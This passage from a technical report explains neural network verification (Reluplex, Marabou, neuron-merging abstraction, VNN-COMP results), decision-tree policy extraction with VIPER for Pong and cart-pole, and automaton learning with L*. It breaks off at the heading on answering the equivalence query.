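Unlike the pixels of a street scene, every input here has a physical meaning, so engineers can write a specification for the network itself. One safety property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. If A is the set of inputs that describe such encounters, the formula is

for every x in A: y_COC > min(y_WL, y_SL, y_WR, y_SR)

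where y_COC is the score for clear of conflict and the others are the scores for weak and strong turns to the left and right. Another property guards against needless alarms. If the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, the score for clear of conflict must stay below a fixed threshold c:

ρ ≥ ρ₀ and v_own ≥ v₁ and v_int ≤ v₂ implies y_COC ≤ c

These two formulas describe only the advisories. Proving that the aircraft will not collide also requires showing that following the advisories keeps the aircraft apart. Katz and his co-authors suggest combining their method with earlier work that identified input regions in which the table-based controller cannot cause a collision.

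### Reluplex and Marabou

Katz and his co-authors built the solver Reluplex to check such properties. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a trial value, then repeatedly corrects one that is out of bounds, which may push others out of bounds, until all are within bounds or no correction is possible. Reluplex represents each ReLU neuron by two variables, one for its weighted sum and one for its output. It temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function and corrects them in the same way.

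The paper's example network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). We want to know whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0.

- The output is too low, so the solver raises y to 0.5.
- The hidden outputs no longer add up to y, so it raises the first one to 0.5.
- That neuron's weighted sum is still 0, so it raises the sum to 0.5 as well.
- The sum equals x, so x becomes 0.5.
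- The second neuron's sum is −x, so it becomes −0.5, and its output correctly stays at 0.

The solver has found an answer, x = 0.5, without considering a neuron's on and off cases separately. It splits a neuron into these two cases only after repairing it several times (five in the experiments). On the ACAS Xu networks, after splitting about 10% of the neurons, the solver could often use tighter bounds to determine whether each of the others was on or off, though the problem remains NP-complete.

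Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, the best of the others solved three, and two solved none. They then used Reluplex to check ten properties of the prototype networks. It proved the property about intruders directly ahead for all 42 networks to which that property applied, in a total of just under eight hours. It proved the threshold property for 41 of 45 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.

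Widening the input range made verification much slower. For one input point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same if each input changes by at most 0.01. For changes of up to 0.1, it took 14,560 seconds, about four hours.

Katz and others published Marabou, a later verifier, in 2019. It also looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, checks them against the ReLUs, and splits cases when necessary.

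### Merging without losing a violation

Elboher and colleagues tried to make these queries easier by giving Marabou a smaller network. They consider networks with one output and properties of the form "y is at most c". More complicated properties can be put in this form by adding a few neurons to the network. For example, "y₂ exceeds y₁ or y₂ exceeds y₃" is true exactly when ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃) is above zero.

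The small network must never give a lower output than the original, so that if its output stays at or below c, the original's does too. Guaranteeing this requires knowing whether increasing each neuron's value raises or lowers the output, but in a trained network the same neuron can usually do both. The first step therefore replaces each neuron with copies that each affect the output in only one direction.

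Suppose a neuron feeds neuron A with weight 3 and neuron B with weight −2. The method makes two copies with the same incoming weights. One keeps only the connection to A and is labelled "pos" because its outgoing weight is positive. The other keeps only the connection to B and is labelled "neg". Each copy may then split again, depending on whether increasing the neurons it feeds raises or lowers the final output. A copy is "inc" if raising its value raises the final output, and "dec" if lowering its value does. The procedure starts at the output, which is inc by definition, and works backwards one layer at a time. Together, the copies carry the same values along the original connections, so the network computes the same function. It has at most four times as many hidden neurons, or up to 1,200 for ACAS Xu.

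Neurons in the same layer and the same class can now merge. The rule for the merged neuron's weights is:

- Each incoming weight is the largest of the members' weights if they are inc, and the smallest if they are dec.
- Each outgoing weight is the sum of the members' weights.

An inc neuron built this way has a value at least as high as that of any neuron merged into it, and it passes that value on with their combined weight, so the merge cannot lower the network's final output. After every possible merge, each hidden layer has at most four neurons.

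The small network from the report's opening section, y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), shows both the rule and its cost. Let x lie between 0 and 1. Both hidden neurons have positive outgoing weights, and raising either raises y, so both are pos and inc. Their incoming weights are 1 and −1, of which the larger is 1, and their outgoing weights add up to 3. The merged network is

y = 3·ReLU(x)

The merged network violates the property "y is at most 2" at x = 1, where it outputs 3. The original network outputs 1 at that input, so the counterexample is spurious. The method then has to split the merged neuron, which here restores the original network, and the property holds there. If the property had been "y is at most 3", the merged network would have been enough to prove it.

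This cycle of checking, testing and splitting is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, and verifiers of hardware and software used it long before it was applied to neural networks. In a larger network, the solver has to choose which neuron to take out of a merged group. Elboher and his co-authors base this choice on the spurious counterexample. For each original neuron, they multiply the difference between one of its incoming weights and the merged weight by the difference between its value at the counterexample and the merged value. They then remove the neuron with the largest product from the group.

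In one example, three neurons have weights of 1, 4 and 2 on an input x₁, and the merged neuron has the largest, 4. At the counterexample, x₁ is 1 and the other input is 0, so the neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2 and the merged neuron has the value 4. The products are 3 × 3 = 9 for the first neuron, 0 for the second and 2 × 2 = 4 for the third, so the procedure removes the first neuron from the merged one. Each step lowers the small network's output or leaves it unchanged, but never takes it below the original network's output. After finitely many steps no neurons remain merged, so the procedure always ends if the solver does.

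### Negative inputs

The example used only x between 0 and 1 because the merging rule can fail for negative inputs. The rule takes the larger of two weights on the assumption that a larger weight gives a larger product, but with a negative input it gives a smaller one. At x = −1 the merged network gives 3·ReLU(−1) = 0, while the original gives 2. Because the merged network's output is too low, a verifier could "prove" that y is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 0, which is false.

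Elboher and his co-authors state their guarantee for every input and omit the proof for lack of space. The guarantee requires the values entering the merged layer to be non-negative. In a figure caption, they explain that this holds because the values are outputs of ReLU neurons. That is true from the second hidden layer on, but the first hidden layer receives the network's own inputs, and the paper gives no rule for negative ones. This gap matters for ACAS Xu because two of its inputs are angles, and angles to the left and right would normally have opposite signs.

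This gap is easy to close by shifting the inputs. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u = x + 1 lies between 0 and 2. The two neurons become ReLU(u − 1) and ReLU(1 − u), and we can treat each constant as a weight on an extra input that is always 1. The merging rule then gives 3·ReLU(u + 1). This is never below the original output, but at x = 1 it is 9 where the original is 1, so a verifier would soon have to undo the merge.

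### What merging gained on ACAS Xu

The experiments compared Marabou with and without merging, with a limit of 20 hours per query. The first set checked two properties on each of the 45 networks. The second set took 20 input points per network and checked whether changing each input by at most 0.1 could make the second-best advisory overtake the best one. The medians cover only queries that both versions solved.

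| | Marabou alone | Marabou with merging |
|---|---|---|
| Two properties, 90 queries: solved | 35 | 58 |
| Median solving time | 63,671 s | 1,045 s |
| Average size of the network that settled the query | 310 | 385 |
| Robustness, 900 queries: solved | 893 | 805 |
| Median solving time | 15.07 s | 0.026 s |
| Average size of the network that settled the query | 310 | 104.4 |

(The size of 310 includes the five inputs and five outputs.)

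On the two properties, merging cut the median time from almost 18 hours to 17 minutes and settled 23 more queries. The networks that settled them were on average larger than the originals, because the first step had multiplied the number of neurons by up to four and refinement then undid many of the merges. Elboher and colleagues presume that these networks were still easier to check because many of the original neurons remained merged.

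Merging made most robustness queries several hundred times faster, but it failed on 88 more of them than plain Marabou did, and the median speedup does not reflect these failures. When a query needs most of the network's detail, the solver spends its time on one spurious counterexample after another. An engineer with two computers could run both versions and stop when either one finishes.

Merging as many neurons as possible and then refining was almost always faster than stopping as soon as the small network broke the property at one of a set of test points. The researchers had expected stopping early to be better, but full merging was faster, presumably because the first few queries on such tiny networks take very little time.

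### Clustering neurons by their behaviour

Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAbstract*, instead merge neurons that take similar values across a set of sample inputs. They group the neurons in each layer by these values using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. One neuron from each cluster stays, with its incoming weights unchanged and the others' outgoing weights added to its own. They search for a number of clusters in each layer that keeps the network's accuracy above a chosen level.

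DeepAbstract presents its method as an advance on that of Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, which had been demonstrated only on networks with five inputs and 300 neurons. DeepAbstract handled images with 784 pixels and networks with thousands of neurons. In some cases, a verifier that ran out of time on the large network could check the small one, and in others the verification time fell from thousands of seconds to hundreds.

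This method loses the one-sided guarantee, so the small network's output may be too high at some inputs and too low at others. In the earlier two-neuron network, with samples at x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, the first neuron's record is (0, 0.1) and the second's is (0.1, 0). These records are close together, so the neurons may end up in one cluster. If the first neuron stays, the result is 3·ReLU(x), the same formula as before. It is wrong by 0.2 at both samples but by 2 at x = −1.

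Ashok and colleagues prove a bound on the error at the samples. It grows from layer to layer with the weights and with the distance between each neuron and the one that replaces it. In the example the bound is 2 × 0.14 = 0.28, which is above the actual error of 0.2. But a proof is unnecessary for the samples alone, since the original network can be run on them. A second theorem adds a term for small changes to the smaller network's input, but two neurons that agree on every sample can still differ at nearby inputs. If every sample is below 5, ReLU(x − 5) and ReLU(10x − 50) are both 0 on all of them, so merging the two causes no error there, but at x = 6 their values are 1 and 10.

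The clustered network is a surrogate, so a proof about it carries over to the original only if the property's margin exceeds a guaranteed error bound for the whole region. The paper transfers robustness proofs from the verifier DeepPoly in this way, which works when the clusters are not too wide. Ashok and his co-authors also suggest using the small network in place of the large one. The proof then applies directly to the network that runs, but that network may not be accurate enough.

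### Proving the abstraction step

So far the engineer has had to trust both the program that merges neurons and the verifier, and either can have bugs. Reluplex, for example, calculates with rounded numbers for speed, and its developers say that their safeguards against rounding errors increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness.

Some verifiers can now produce a proof that a small independent program can check. A counterexample needs no such proof because anyone can run the network on it, but it is harder to document that no counterexample exists. Marabou's proof is a tree with a branch for every case it checked, and the tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Until recently, these proofs could not cover merging, because no verifier could document the step from the large network to the small one.

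Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a proof in two parts. The first, which Marabou can already produce, shows that the property holds for the small network. The second shows that if the property holds for the small network, it also holds for the original. The program attempts the proofs only after the verifier has found no counterexample, so it does not waste effort on abstractions that are too coarse.

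They work this out for the merging method used in CORA, a verification toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, not for the pos/neg and inc/dec rule. CORA first computes interval bounds for every neuron over the allowed inputs. It then removes a group of neurons with similar bounds and adds their possible contribution to the next layer as an interval. In the two-neuron network with x between 0 and 1, the second neuron is always 0. CORA can remove it and add 2·[0, 0] = 0, which leaves y = ReLU(x) with no error, whereas the pos/neg and inc/dec rule gave 3·ReLU(x). The advantage depends on the input range. For x between −1 and 1, removing both neurons gives only the loose interval [0, 3], the same as plain interval analysis.

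Each removal is also simple to check. The checking program receives both networks and confirms, layer by layer, that the remaining weights are unchanged and that the added intervals are correct. It doesn't have to decide which neurons to merge, and it has so little to compute that it can use exact arithmetic. The proofs should also be shorter, since the small network has fewer neurons to split on. Elboher and colleagues have not yet measured this. They call their paper work in progress and leave the implementation and its evaluation for later.

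### How large a network can be verified

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 25 sets of test problems. One set uses the ACAS Xu networks and has ten properties, 186 queries and a limit of 116 seconds per query. In the original experiments, some of these queries took days or never finished.

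With about 13,000 parameters, the ACAS Xu networks are now among the smaller ones on the list. Classifiers for small photographs have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the largest network, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million. But a network can be on the list even if a tool failed to answer the question posed about it. The questions about large networks are also narrow. Each question about VGG-16 covers only changes to some of the pixels in one photograph, and the easiest covers changes to a single pixel.

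Questions that cover a controller's whole range of operation involve much smaller networks. One set is about whether a safety condition holds in every state of a control system, and its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Another is about the stability of a small simulated drone and uses a network with 275 parameters. The exception is a family of networks with up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero. These networks are easier to analyse because they have only two inputs and a lattice structure. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor measure of what verifiers can do.

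α,β-CROWN won. On the main set of problems it settled 2,575 queries, 1,493 of them with a proof that the property holds and the rest with a counterexample. It bounds each neuron with straight lines, as in the chord method, runs on a graphics processor and splits cases where the bounds are too loose. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools are converging on this design. Marabou was not among the seven ranked tools, and none of the seven descriptions mentions merging neurons. In competition at least, faster bounds on the full network have done more than smaller networks.

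The results also support the case for checkable proofs. Three of the seven tools gave wrong or unsupported answers on the main problems; one gave 55, another 5 and the third 2. The organizers found that a counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the machines round differently. When they accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, five tools had answers marked wrong. Two of the problem sets exist only to expose such errors. In one, every property is false and the counterexamples are hard to find, so a tool that claims a proof probably has a bug. The organizers eventually want to require a proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

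### What an engineer can read

A fully merged ACAS Xu network has at most 24 hidden neurons, few enough to print on a page, but an engineer still could not learn from it why the system advises a left turn. Each weight into a merged neuron is the largest or smallest in a group, and different weights may come from different members of the group, so the merged neuron may not resemble any neuron in the trained network. The class labels give only a direction, up or down. The merged network's output is an upper bound on one score and can be far above it, so it does not predict the advisory either. A different property may also lead to different merges and therefore a different small network.

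An engineer could learn from the final size, at most, how much of the network's detail a property depends on. About a third of the original size was enough, on average, for the robustness queries that merging settled. Elboher et al. conclude that networks often contain many unneeded neurons, which is true for proving that property but does not mean that the aircraft could fly without them.

Real counterexamples are far more informative, because each one is a specific encounter, with a distance, two angles and two speeds, that an engineer can draw. Reluplex found a counterexample to the rule that, with a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network must advise either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict". The network disagreed with the lookup table in that case, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it.

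In another case, the counterexamples showed that the requirement itself needed correcting. Under this requirement, "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow, but 35 of the 36 networks tested violated it. The developers traced this to a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, which can keep an advisory in place after the danger has passed, and decided that the behaviour was acceptable.

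## Pong and cart-pole: replacing a network with a decision tree

The merged ACAS Xu networks were useful only for proofs, not for flying an aircraft. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a neural network to control a system, trained a decision tree to imitate it, and then verified the tree, which can also control the system in the network's place.

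A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each internal node compares one input with a threshold, for example to test whether the ball is more than 12 units from the left wall, and each leaf gives an action. The inputs that lead to a given leaf form a box, because each test uses only one input. A proof tool can check these boxes one at a time, whereas a ReLU network can have exponentially many linear pieces.

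### Policies, Q-values and imitation

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state of a system. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error from numerical rewards. In the Atari game Pong, for example, the reward is 1 for each point won and −1 for each point lost.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. V(s) is the expected total reward from following the policy from state s onward. The difference V(s) − Q(s, a) is therefore the expected reward lost by taking action a once instead of the policy's action.

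Learning a tree directly from rewards is difficult. Bastani and colleagues tried an existing method on cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced. After 200,000 practice runs, the tree scored 104 out of 200. Imitation learning is easier because the network can provide the right action for any state.

The simplest form of imitation, behaviour cloning, records the states the network visits and the actions it takes, then fits a tree to them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, explain why this often fails. A small mistake takes the tree into states the network never visited, where it has no examples to follow, so it makes more mistakes. If the tree errs with probability ε at each of T steps, and each error can spoil all the remaining steps, the total loss of reward can reach T²ε.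 With 200 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is up to 40 steps' worth of reward.

An earlier method called DAgger runs the tree and labels each state it reaches with the action the network would have taken there. The training data therefore includes examples of how to recover from the tree's own mistakes. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate networks and found that DAgger worked better than behaviour cloning on both simple control tasks and simulated robots.

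### How VIPER builds a tree

VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, adds Q-values to DAgger. It repeats these steps:

1. Run the current tree and record the states it visits. In the first round, the network acts instead.
2. Label each state with the action the network would take, and add it to the records from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from the records, choosing each state with probability proportional to V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), the cost of the worst action there.
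4. Fit a new tree to this set with CART, a standard algorithm that adds one split at a time.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in validation. For Pong it ran 80 rounds of ten games each.

Suppose the network's predicted future score is 10 points. When the ball is far away and moving off, even the worst action lowers this only to 9.99, so the state has a weight of 0.01. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst action loses a point, so the weight is 1. If CART can add one more split, it might correct either 500 errors in states of the first kind or 10 in states of the second. The first split corrects more errors, but the weighted totals are 5 and 10, so VIPER makes the second. It therefore uses few nodes on states where the action hardly matters.

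Bastani and colleagues also give an example in which counting errors picks the wrong policy. The player starts in the middle of a corridor. A door near the left end leads to a reward of T, and the right end gives a slightly smaller reward. The best policy is to walk left and take the door. A policy that always goes left differs from the best one only at the door but gets no reward, while a policy that always goes right differs almost everywhere and gets nearly the maximum.

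VIPER needed much smaller trees than unweighted DAgger. To play Atari Pong perfectly, winning all 21 points, VIPER needed 769 nodes and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, they needed 127 and 3,459. Checking DAgger's perfect tree took more than ten times as long as checking VIPER's.

The theoretical guarantee behind the weighting does not fully cover VIPER, because it requires a convex training problem, meaning one with no misleading local optima, and fitting a decision tree is not convex. Li and colleagues raise two further objections. VIPER's weight treats every wrong action in a state as equally bad, even if one is far worse than another. VIPER also trains on states reached when the tree plays, which the network might never reach itself, and these can change the tree's structure and make it less consistent with the network. Li and colleagues' alternative scores every action separately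 and can train the tree on the network's recorded play alone.

### Robustness in Atari Pong

The Pong tree's only inputs are seven numbers, extracted from the screen image, that describe the ball and the paddle. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most verification tasks need a model written in terms of such quantities anyway.

The first property they checked was robustness to changes of up to ε in each input. For a tree, the largest safe ε can be found by measuring the distance to every leaf with a different action and taking the smallest. Suppose the ball is at position 10 with speed 1, and one such leaf requires a position above 12 and a speed of at most 0.5. Reaching it means changing the position by 2 and the speed by 0.5, so its distance is 2, the larger of the two changes.

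They did this at five randomly chosen states, and each took just under 2.9 seconds. For comparison, they trained a network on the same seven inputs and gave it to Reluplex, the solver first used on ACAS Xu. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth. Reluplex also located the limit only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree method.

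Kohler and colleagues point out that such timings compare two very different pieces of software as well as two kinds of policy, so they are little evidence of which policy is easier for a person to understand. The timings still matter to an engineer who needs a proof, although network verifiers have become much faster since 2018. The larger limitation is that a robust tree can still lose. Bastani and colleagues chose to verify robustness mainly because they could check it without a model of the game, which they did not have for Atari Pong.

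### A counterexample in toy Pong

To prove that a tree never loses, "Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" uses a simpler version of Pong whose rules are known exactly. A ball bounces without friction off the top and side walls of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high. The player moves an 8-unit paddle along the bottom, and the game ends if the ball gets past it. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that, like the network, played perfectly in 50 test games of 250 steps each.

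The proof shows that the ball always returns to the upper half of the screen. The ball starts there, and its vertical speed is at least 1 unit per step, so it has time to travel down and back up within 40 steps. If it always returns, the same argument applies again, and the player never loses. The game and the tree are both piecewise linear, so 40 steps of play can be written as one formula of linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or". Z3, a general solver for such formulas, then searches for a starting state from which the ball does not return.

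Z3 found that the paddle can oscillate and miss the ball when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. None of the 50 test games had revealed this.

Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample and found a region where the tree clearly chose a bad action. They added one question at the top of the tree to give a safer action there. A second fix, extending the paddle from 8 units to 9, also worked. Z3 proved for each repaired version that the player never loses, and every check took less than five seconds. Unlike the first fix, which changes the controller, the second changes the environment (E in the opening section's notation), and engineers can rarely do that on a road as they can in a video game.

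In a footnote, they add that the original network did not fail on this counterexample, but that they had "no way of knowing" whether it failed elsewhere. Extraction had therefore introduced the tree's fault, even though the tree scored as well as the network in testing. Likewise, the proof of the repaired tree is little evidence about the network, which may behave differently in states that neither encountered in training.

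### Ten steps of cart-pole

The cart-pole proofs relied on stronger approximations. The task was to drive the cart to the right without letting the pole fall, and a three-node tree with a single test achieved the maximum score. The requirement covers an unlimited number of steps, but Bastani and colleagues checked only the first ten. They also replaced the true equations of motion with linear ones, which are accurate while the pole is nearly upright. Z3 then proved the property in 1.5 seconds.

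König, Marton and colleagues (2026) show in *VESPA* that a tree can pass a ten-step check and still fail later. They used VIPER to extract 21 new trees for the standard balancing task and tried to verify them for 200 steps. None passed, and for 20 of them they found actual starting states that led to failure. Three trees had close to the maximum average score, and all three passed a ten-step check. One of the three failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 games would have had about one chance in 8,300 of exposing it. The 2018 tree was not among the 21, but it was made in the same way.

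Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove stability, which means that the pole eventually comes to rest upright instead of merely staying above a certain height. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, because the reward didn't require it. They therefore trained a new tree to imitate a controller from classical control theory instead of the neural network. This controller is stable by design, at least for the linear approximation. The new tree had three nodes, with a linear formula at each leaf. They used a polynomial approximation of the motion to prove it stable for starting states within 0.03 of upright and at rest, which took 3.9 seconds.

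### Deploying the tree or the network

As with any surrogate, a proof about the tree applies to the network only with a guaranteed error bound. The verified tree should therefore control the system itself, since the proof then needs no such bound.

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained networks to fly simulated drones that exchange messages while searching for targets on a 20-by-20 grid. They distilled each network into a decision tree of about 1,800 internal nodes, which agreed with the network on 97.9% of decisions. They then checked the trees with PRISM, a tool for verifying systems that involve probabilities. For five drones, the estimated chance of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, below the 1% limit.

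To carry this over to the networks, they derived the bound

p_network ≤ p_tree + H·ε

where H is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the rate of disagreement. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the bound is about 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. A guarantee below 1% would require no more than one disagreement in about 28,600 decisions. The trees disagreed with the networks about once in 48, and the validation set of 20,000 decisions would have been too small to establish the lower rate anyway.

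Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this and rely on simulation instead. In 10,000 episodes, drones controlled by the networks collided 0.2% of the time. This is good evidence, but they could have obtained it without the trees. Even the result for the trees is not a strict guarantee, because PRISM's model of the neighbouring drones came from 1,000 sample runs.

Deploying the tree instead of the network reduces performance if the network is better. In toy Pong and cart-pole, both achieved the maximum score, so an engineer could discard the network with no measurable loss.

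### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should use interpretable models from the start wherever errors can seriously harm people. Her examples are mostly predictions in medicine and criminal justice, but her main argument applies equally to controllers. An explanation that matched the network completely could replace the network, and any other explanation is wrong somewhere. If an explanation is right for 90% of decisions, the user does not know which decisions are in the other 10%.

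Two models that agree on outputs may also use different variables to produce them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model could reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS never used it.

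She also rejects the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed data set. The larger gains came from reading the models to find errors in the data, then correcting those errors. A black box with an explanation also gives the engineer two models to debug instead of one.

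Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computation. Finding the smallest accurate tree is a hard optimization problem, and she criticizes CART for avoiding it by choosing one split at a time. She says such methods may use 200 conditions when five would be enough. VIPER relies on CART, so its 769-node tree for Pong may be far larger than necessary.

She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require developers to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. VIPER is compatible with both, since it uses the network only to train a decision tree, which then replaces the network.

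### Replies to Rudin

Replacing a black box with an interpretable model does sometimes reduce accuracy. In tests reported in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature. Predictors built from the black box's explanations also lost little accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) argues that there is no general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, but accepts that very small models almost always lose some accuracy. That loss matters for verification because small models are the easiest to check.

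Others defend approximate explanations. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system highlighted the relevant parts of the X-ray. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that we rely on human experts whose explanations may be unreliable, and recommends testing explanations instead of abandoning them.

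These replies are convincing for a doctor who can weigh the system's advice against other evidence, but they don't help a proof tool, which needs premises that always hold. So if a small tree can perform the task, Rudin's argument seems stronger for verification than for the medical decisions she had in mind.

It is harder to say how often a small tree can replace a network. Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for data with meaningful features, such as age or the position of a ball. She acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages on images, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into those networks too. The Pong tree did not have to process images because it started from extracted positions and speeds. In a real system, another component would have to extract these from a camera, and a proof about the tree would not cover that component's errors.

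*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends Rudin's argument to language models. It argues that explanations added after training can succeed but are not guaranteed to, because standard training optimizes only for prediction.

### When the tree has 9,757 nodes

Bastani and colleagues also tested VIPER on half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. Its tree earned a reward of 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189. But the tree had 9,757 nodes, and they did not report verifying it.

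Following one decision through such a tree is still easy, because it takes about 13 comparisons to reach a leaf if the tree is well balanced. Understanding the whole policy would mean reading nearly 4,900 leaves. Kohler and colleagues separate these two meanings of interpretability and argue that counting nodes measures neither properly. They translate every policy into a plain Python program, then use its running time to estimate the effort of following one decision and its length to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy. A tree can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, and a very deep tree can be harder to read than a small network.

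No single type of policy best balanced performance and readability across the tasks. The small policies almost always matched the networks they imitated on simple control problems, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes VIPER as limited to problems with few inputs and poorly suited to continuous control.

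Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors extract the parts of their drone trees that lead to likely collisions. These parts have 8 to 15 nodes, and the rest of the tree is meant for the proof tool rather than for human readers.

### Repairing trees with counterexamples

In toy Pong, a person read the counterexample and repaired the tree by hand. König and colleagues automate this step. They start with trees that newer methods train directly by reinforcement learning, so there is no network to imitate. Their verifier takes the box of all starting states, cuts it along the tree's splits, and calculates where each piece can go in one time step. It then repeats this for the next time step. As with intervals, the calculated boxes may be slightly too large, so a reported failure may not be real.

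When a box reaches an unsafe state, the program traces it back to earlier states from which the tree might still have recovered. It then trains the tree further, starting half of the practice runs from those states, and verifies the tree again.

They tested this on mountain car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. None of the original trees was guaranteed to get the car to the top within 200 steps from every starting position. After at most five rounds of repair, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the tree would always do so. Further training without the counterexamples also succeeded in 46 of 60 runs, so much of the gain came from training and checking repeatedly.

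Cart-pole was harder. The average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 for training without counterexamples. No run proved 200 steps safe, and 40 of the 48 runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. The repaired trees also balanced the pole for less time, an average of 423 steps out of 500 instead of 496. König and colleagues suggest this is because the repair training stopped each episode at step 200.

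## Recurrent networks: extracting a finite-state machine

The Pong tree chose each action from the current position and speed of the ball. Other tasks require memory. For example, a program that checks whether a closing bracket belongs in a string has to know how many brackets are still open. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state vector, from each symbol to the next. After the last symbol, a classifier reads the state vector and accepts or rejects the string. The network's language is the set of strings it accepts.

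A recurrent network with a single number h as its state can recognize the strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. Let x be −1 for an a and 1 for a b, start with h = 1, and update h after each symbol by

h ← tanh(2·x·h)

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. An a flips the sign of h and a b keeps it, so the network accepts if h ends up positive. On the string aba, h goes from 1 to −0.964, then −0.959, then 0.958. The size of h changes at every step, so the network has infinitely many possible states, but h always stays above 0.95 or below −0.95.

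### Why an automaton suits a model checker

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) performs the same task with two states, "even" and "odd". Each a switches the state, each b leaves it unchanged, and the DFA accepts the string if the final state is "even". A language is called regular if some finite automaton can recognize it.

A model checker explores every state of a finite model to check whether a specification holds. Suppose the system must never accept a string with exactly one a. A second automaton can track this with three states: no a so far, one a, and more than one. The model checker runs both automata side by side, which gives at most 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of states. Only four of these can occur, and the accepting state, "even", never occurs together with "one a", so the requirement holds for strings of every length. Verifiers built for feedforward networks can handle a recurrent network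 by copying its layers once per symbol, but each copy adds neurons, and the proof covers only strings up to a chosen length.

### Angluin's L* algorithm

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, learns an automaton by querying a "teacher". The algorithm can ask whether a given string is in the language (a membership query) or whether a proposed automaton is correct (an equivalence query). If the automaton is incorrect, the teacher must supply a counterexample, which is a string that the automaton gets wrong.

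To learn to recognize strings with an even number of a's, L* first queries the empty string, written ε (yes), then a (no) and b (yes). Since b gets the same answer as ε, L* provisionally maps both to the same state. The string a gets a different answer, so it becomes a second state. L* then queries aa (yes) and ab (no), and provisionally maps aa to the first state and ab to the second. After these five membership queries, each state has a destination for each letter, so L* proposes the two-state automaton, and the teacher confirms it.

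A counterexample comes up if the language is instead the strings in which the number of a's is a multiple of three. Now aa gets the answer no, like a, and L* wrongly treats them as one state. Its first proposal accepts only strings without any a's. The teacher returns aaa, which is in the language although the automaton rejects it. L* then looks for an ending that separates the strings it had confused. Adding an a to each of them works, since aa is not in the language and aaa is. This ending becomes a new column in the table:

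| String | Nothing added | a added |
|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | no |
| a | no | no |
| aa | no | yes |

The three rows differ, so L* proposes three states, which is the correct number. For any regular language, L* finds the smallest automaton that recognizes it exactly, and the number of steps grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. This is guaranteed only if the teacher answers every query correctly.

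### Answering the equivalence query

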